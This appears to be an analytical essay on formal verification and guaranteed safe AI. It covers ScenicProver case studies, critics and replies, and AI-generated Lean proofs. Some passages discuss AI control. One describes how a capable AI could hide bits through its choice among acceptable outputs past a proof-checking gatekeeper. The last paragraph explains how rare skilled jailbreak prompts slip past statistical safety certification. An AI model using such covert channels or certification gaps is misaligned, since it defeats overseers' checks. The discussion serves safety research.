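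The first case study is a simplified braking car that has to stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance by taking the median of the readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's contract guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's guarantees the same in clear weather. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved the behaviour of the median filter in Lean. With that proof, the sensor contracts cover 35% of the simulated scenes without any testing, so the tool can use its whole testing budget on the other 65%.

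After eight hours of tests, the perception system met its accuracy contract in at least 95.59% of runs, counting the proved scenes as successes. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes meet theirs in at least 99%. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so both contracts hold in at least

95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%

of runs. Each figure has a confidence of 99.9%, and the tool multiplies them to get 99.8%. This multiplication requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, but here the assumption hardly matters. Subtracting the two 0.1% chances of error from 100% also gives 99.8%, and that works without independence.

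In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind and must stay at least 1 metre from the wall and the ground.

| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered without testing | 35% | 53% |
| Bound without using sensor guarantees | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound using them | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Each bound took eight hours of simulation. For the braking car, ScenicProver beat the eight-hour baseline after 15 minutes. None of the drone's simulated runs failed, so its bound improved only because the proved scenes were counted as successes, which roughly halves the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence.

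Only the drone baseline tested the system as a monolith, although Vin and colleagues describe both baselines that way. The braking baseline tested whether the perception system's estimate stayed within 0.1 metres of the truth, and 220 of 3,594 valid runs failed. Many of those errors may have been harmless, as some of AlexNet's were. Testing the 5-metre requirement directly might have given a higher bound, so the braking comparison shows the value of the sensor guarantees more clearly than the value of dividing up the system. The bound of 94.59% is also modest for a brake, since it is compatible with a failure in about one run in 18.

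Proofs may be getting faster to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking car's proofs by hand, which took significant time, and one proof used a kind of arithmetic that is undecidable in general. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, although the two case studies were similarly complex. Lean checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

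The guarantees have other limits. They apply to the simulated system and cover only runs of finite length. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The tool also takes a manufacturer's promise as given, so if the promise is false, the reported confidence does not reflect that.

### Where component requirements come from

Contracts require a specification for each component, which system-level specification was meant to avoid. In 2022 Seshia and his co-authors wrote that verifying a system by components requires engineers to formally specify those components, and that this may be impossible for perception. They hoped algorithms would infer the contracts from an analysis of the whole system. In ScenicProver, people still write the contracts, and generating them from the top-level requirement is future work.

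The braking case study has a perception contract only because its perception system outputs a distance and the simulator provides the true distance. The simulated camera returns that true distance with random noise added. It uses no images or neural network, so the study doesn't test whether the method can handle the component that made specification difficult.

The detector requirements that Dreossi and colleagues derived from Φ also depend on the environment model E. They calculated their region for a stationary vehicle. If E included vehicles that pull out suddenly, a missed detection that was harmless at 25 mph and 45 metres could become dangerous. Φ itself is less simple than it looks, because a car that must keep its distance from every object will brake for a plastic bag. Exempting plastic bags requires separating harmless objects from dangerous ones, which is part of the classification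 problem Seshia wanted to set aside.

A simulator offers a way to write a contract for a pedestrian detector. The detector must report a pedestrian whenever the simulator has placed one in view. The contract does not have to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the simulator's library of human figures becomes the definition. If the library has no wheelchair users, a detector can satisfy the contract even if it cannot recognise one.

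## Whether the approach can scale to advanced AI: sceptics and replies

Seshia co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a proposal that goes well beyond cars and taxiing aircraft to systems that may be more intelligent than humans. He and his co-authors argue that developers of sufficiently risky or capable AI systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests alone can't supply one.

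The paper has seventeen authors. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, of Oxford University, led the drafting. Seshia is one of six core authors, as is Max Tegmark of MIT. Seshia put his name to the paper's claims, but they are collective, so they are weaker evidence of his views than the papers from his own group.

In guaranteed safe AI, the world model corresponds to the environment model E and the safety specification to Φ. A verifier produces a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as it is given more computation. The definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect of the system that matters to the specification. This is hard to reconcile with Seshia's own papers, in which the hardest part of modelling E is accounting for variables nobody has thought of.

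Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
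| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: an automated search that adapts its tests to the system's responses | 10: a sound bound on failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

By this scale, much of Seshia's work falls short of a strong guarantee, which Dalrymple and colleagues say requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Falsification of the braking car is roughly level 4. ScenicProver comes closer because it gives a bound after a limited amount of testing. Dalrymple and colleagues are more generous about world models. They cite work on aircraft and self-driving cars by Seshia's group as examples of hand-built models, and say this approach would reach level 4 or 5. But level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law, and nobody has such a proof for the simulators his group used.

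All these guarantees depend on the world model. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another core author, want to make some harms physically impossible. In 2023 they called provable safety the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. As the joint paper describes their scheme, sensors, memory chips and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications and reveal any tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these parts, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens even if the AI controlling it tries to. The joint paper includes this idea as one option among many and says there may be other routes to a guarantee.

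### Proofs and the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot guarantee what happens in the world. His example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson also cites Seshia's 2022 article as evidence that strong guarantees are out of reach even for self-driving cars.

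Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains a popular tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but he thinks anyone who tackles the problem of safety with a world model has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

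Seshia spoke at the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit (2025) in San Francisco, but no recording or text appears to be public. His answers to the sceptics therefore have to be reconstructed from his papers, most of which predate the criticisms. He largely agrees with the sceptics on this objection. In the October 2017 revision of their paper on verified AI, Seshia and colleagues write that in many scenarios, such as autonomous driving, it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to build AI systems that are correct by construction. They cite undecidability and the difficulty of modelling the environment.

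That sentence is not in the July 2016 version, and the point is milder in the 2022 article. The concession is still large, because driving is the application his group has studied most, and its main safety requirement can be written in one line. His remedy, runtime assurance, gives a reason to keep using formal methods on cars, but it doesn't show that they can provide a guarantee for a system that can affect the world in far more ways.

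The joint paper's first reply is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose engineers prove that a system is safe for n steps according to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ten steps a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the probability of running without an error is about 96.5% after one hour and 70% after ten. Even a tiny error rate therefore soon weakens the guarantee, and engineers also need some way to establish that rate.

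Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This would be a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds if his alternative left assumptions unstated, but his list of threats would make them explicit too. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be acting in a world that someone can model accurately. This argument is weaker, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas an attacker needs to predict the results of only one. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

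Nora Ammann, who contributed to the joint paper, has replied to the critics at more length. She says a world model must be accurate but need not be exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. She also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The engineers couldn't model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. But as she acknowledges, the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot's success shows that a rough model can be good enough to win at table tennis, which is a much lower standard than a safety guarantee.

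Ammann also suggests proving safety only over short periods, with a backup controller ready to take over, as in SOTER. This makes each proof easier, but the chance of a modelling error still builds up over a long journey unless a monitor detects the error in time.

### Biology and human minds

The two sides disagree most about the DNA synthesiser. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for machines that verify that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". To show the scale of the problem, Dickson notes that researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

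Omohundro replies that they never proposed this. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing else. That is much more feasible, and it resembles Seshia's advice to change the problem when it is too hard. The board would still have to work out the biology when it draws up the list. The joint paper also includes a more ambitious example, a "bioengineering agent" that checks whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, and the critics' objection applies in full to that.

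Ammann defends an intermediate version. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. She accepts that this is beyond current capabilities and that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test would not cover DNA that codes for a toxin, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

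Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest a nondeterministic model, but this has the same problem as in the example of the swerving drivers. No car can pass verification if the model allows too many behaviours, while a narrower model leaves out things people actually do.

Seshia wants learned models of drivers to come with guarantees about how accurate their predictions are. Drivers are fairly easy to model because they act on the car mainly through the steering and pedals. A model of people talking to an AI system would have to predict what they will believe and do after reading the system's answers. Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is poorly suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their differences average out over a large group.

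### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds first objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify verification, but he thinks it would make the conclusions irrelevant. Seshia's own figures support the objection about size, since in 2022 the largest networks his group had used in the braking example had up to 60 million parameters, and a model with 3 billion is 50 times larger.

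Seshia's papers recommend replacing the network with a simpler abstraction that a verifier can analyse, or surrounding it with runtime assurance. Ammann largely agrees that the parameters of large models are intractable, but says the guarantees were never meant to cover them. In the design she defends, the AI must submit each output to a gatekeeper, which lets the output through only if there is a valid proof that it meets the specification.

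A very capable AI might still hide a message in its choice among several acceptable outputs. If there are 1,000 acceptable plans, its choice can convey about ten bits of information, and each further plan it submits can convey more. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is impractical, Ammann would accept a limit on the number of bits.

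The gatekeeper is a convincing reply to the objection about size, because checking a proof does not require understanding the system that produced it. But someone still has to write a specification for the output, and the proofs have to be practical to produce routinely.

### Cheaper proofs

Seshia is more optimistic about the effort that proofs require. In the abstract of his 2025 keynote, he describes using machine learning throughout formal methods, from the solvers to writing formal models from ordinary language. One of his principles is "verification by reduction to synthesis", which turns the search for a proof into a search for a missing piece of that proof.

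Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the task is to prove that it never reaches 7. Checking one step at a time isn't enough, because 5 is an allowed value and the next step from 5 leads to 7. The proof also needs the fact that the counter is always even, which is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out 7. Such a fact is called an inductive invariant. A learning algorithm can propose candidate invariants, and a solver can check each one and return a counterexample if it fails. The learner can be a large language model that is often wrong, because a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the proof unsound.

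Language models have since produced proofs on a scale that few people expected. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a test on software in October 2026. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs came to 180 million lines.

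These results fit Seshia's scheme. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions. S is the code that runs from 239 entry points in the libraries, and the proofs average about 750,000 lines per entry point. E is a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Φ requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.

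The project is strong evidence for Seshia's view that learning can make verification scale, and for Ammann's prediction that automated proofs could transform software security. It is much weaker evidence about learned systems. All the code was conventional, and the requirement not to crash is among the easiest to state. A library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy it. Proofs about software also do not settle Dickson's doubt that AI would help in time with models of the physical world.

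### Verified code instead of networks

Max Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, would use this progress to avoid deploying the most powerful networks. The networks would instead discover new algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, with proofs that the programs meet a human-written specification. He calls this vericoding. In his group's 2025 tests, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those rates are probably already out of date. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of their learned knowledge into code.

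Hatfield-Dodds had argued a year earlier that verified software would not compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He was happy to use verified software wherever it did better, but thought learned systems would still do the rest and their risks would remain. Seshia's work suggests the further difficulty that vericoding starts from a specification, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian, so a better tool for writing programs wouldn't help with that task.

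Seshia avoids much of the problem by keeping the network and limiting what it can do. The system then loses performance only when the backup takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that specifications and verification methods are expensive to develop but reusable, so checking each new AI system should cost less than the last. This is plausible for the no-crash requirement, which worked for 123 libraries, but less so for systems that each need a new world model.

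Hatfield-Dodds also considers it unstable to rely on AI that only answers questions. With a few lines of code, a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. Omohundro responds that important machines and computers should refuse commands that come without a valid proof, though this would work only for machines that had been rebuilt to do so.

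### An assistant has no minimum distance

A general-purpose assistant has no obvious equivalent of the braking car's simple system-level requirement to keep its distance. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Another option is to specify a measurable substitute for harm, but a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may satisfy it while still doing harm.

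They reply that AI can help draft and criticise specifications, that most other approaches to AI safety also need specifications, and that a system-level requirement is sometimes easier to write. They cite Seshia's 2022 article for the last point, but his papers do not extend the idea to open conversation. The 2016 version calls specifying a learned component "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The 2022 article lists natural language processing among the tasks with the same problem as perception, and says that autonomous vehicles and similar systems largely shaped its views.

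Ammann does not consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open. She recommends it for domains with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This frustrates critics, who say that supporters point to narrow, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI when asked why they are necessary.

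A general-purpose model can still do particular jobs that have a specification. In one example from the joint paper, a language model translates a program from C to Rust. The Rust program must behave the same way as the C program and be free of certain kinds of security flaw, and a verifier can check this without any definition of a good assistant. The guarantee covers only the translated program, not anything else the model might write.

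Other researchers want guarantees about language models themselves. In a May 2026 seminar, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, Gagandeep Singh argued that people are wrong to dismiss formal verification as unscalable for these models, and presented a new class of efficient methods. If such a guarantee is a probability, it depends on a distribution D, as the guarantees for cars do. For a language model, D is a distribution of prompts.

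Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 prompts from D and the model answers all of them safely. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on D is then below about 0.1%. A service that receives ten million such prompts a day could still have up to 10,000 failures daily. Now suppose that one prompt in a million in D is a skilled attempt to get round the model's safeguards, and that the model fails on every one. The evaluators have only a 0.3% chance of drawing any of these prompts, so they would almost certainly issue the same certificate, even though an attacker could send only prompts of this kind and succeed every time.
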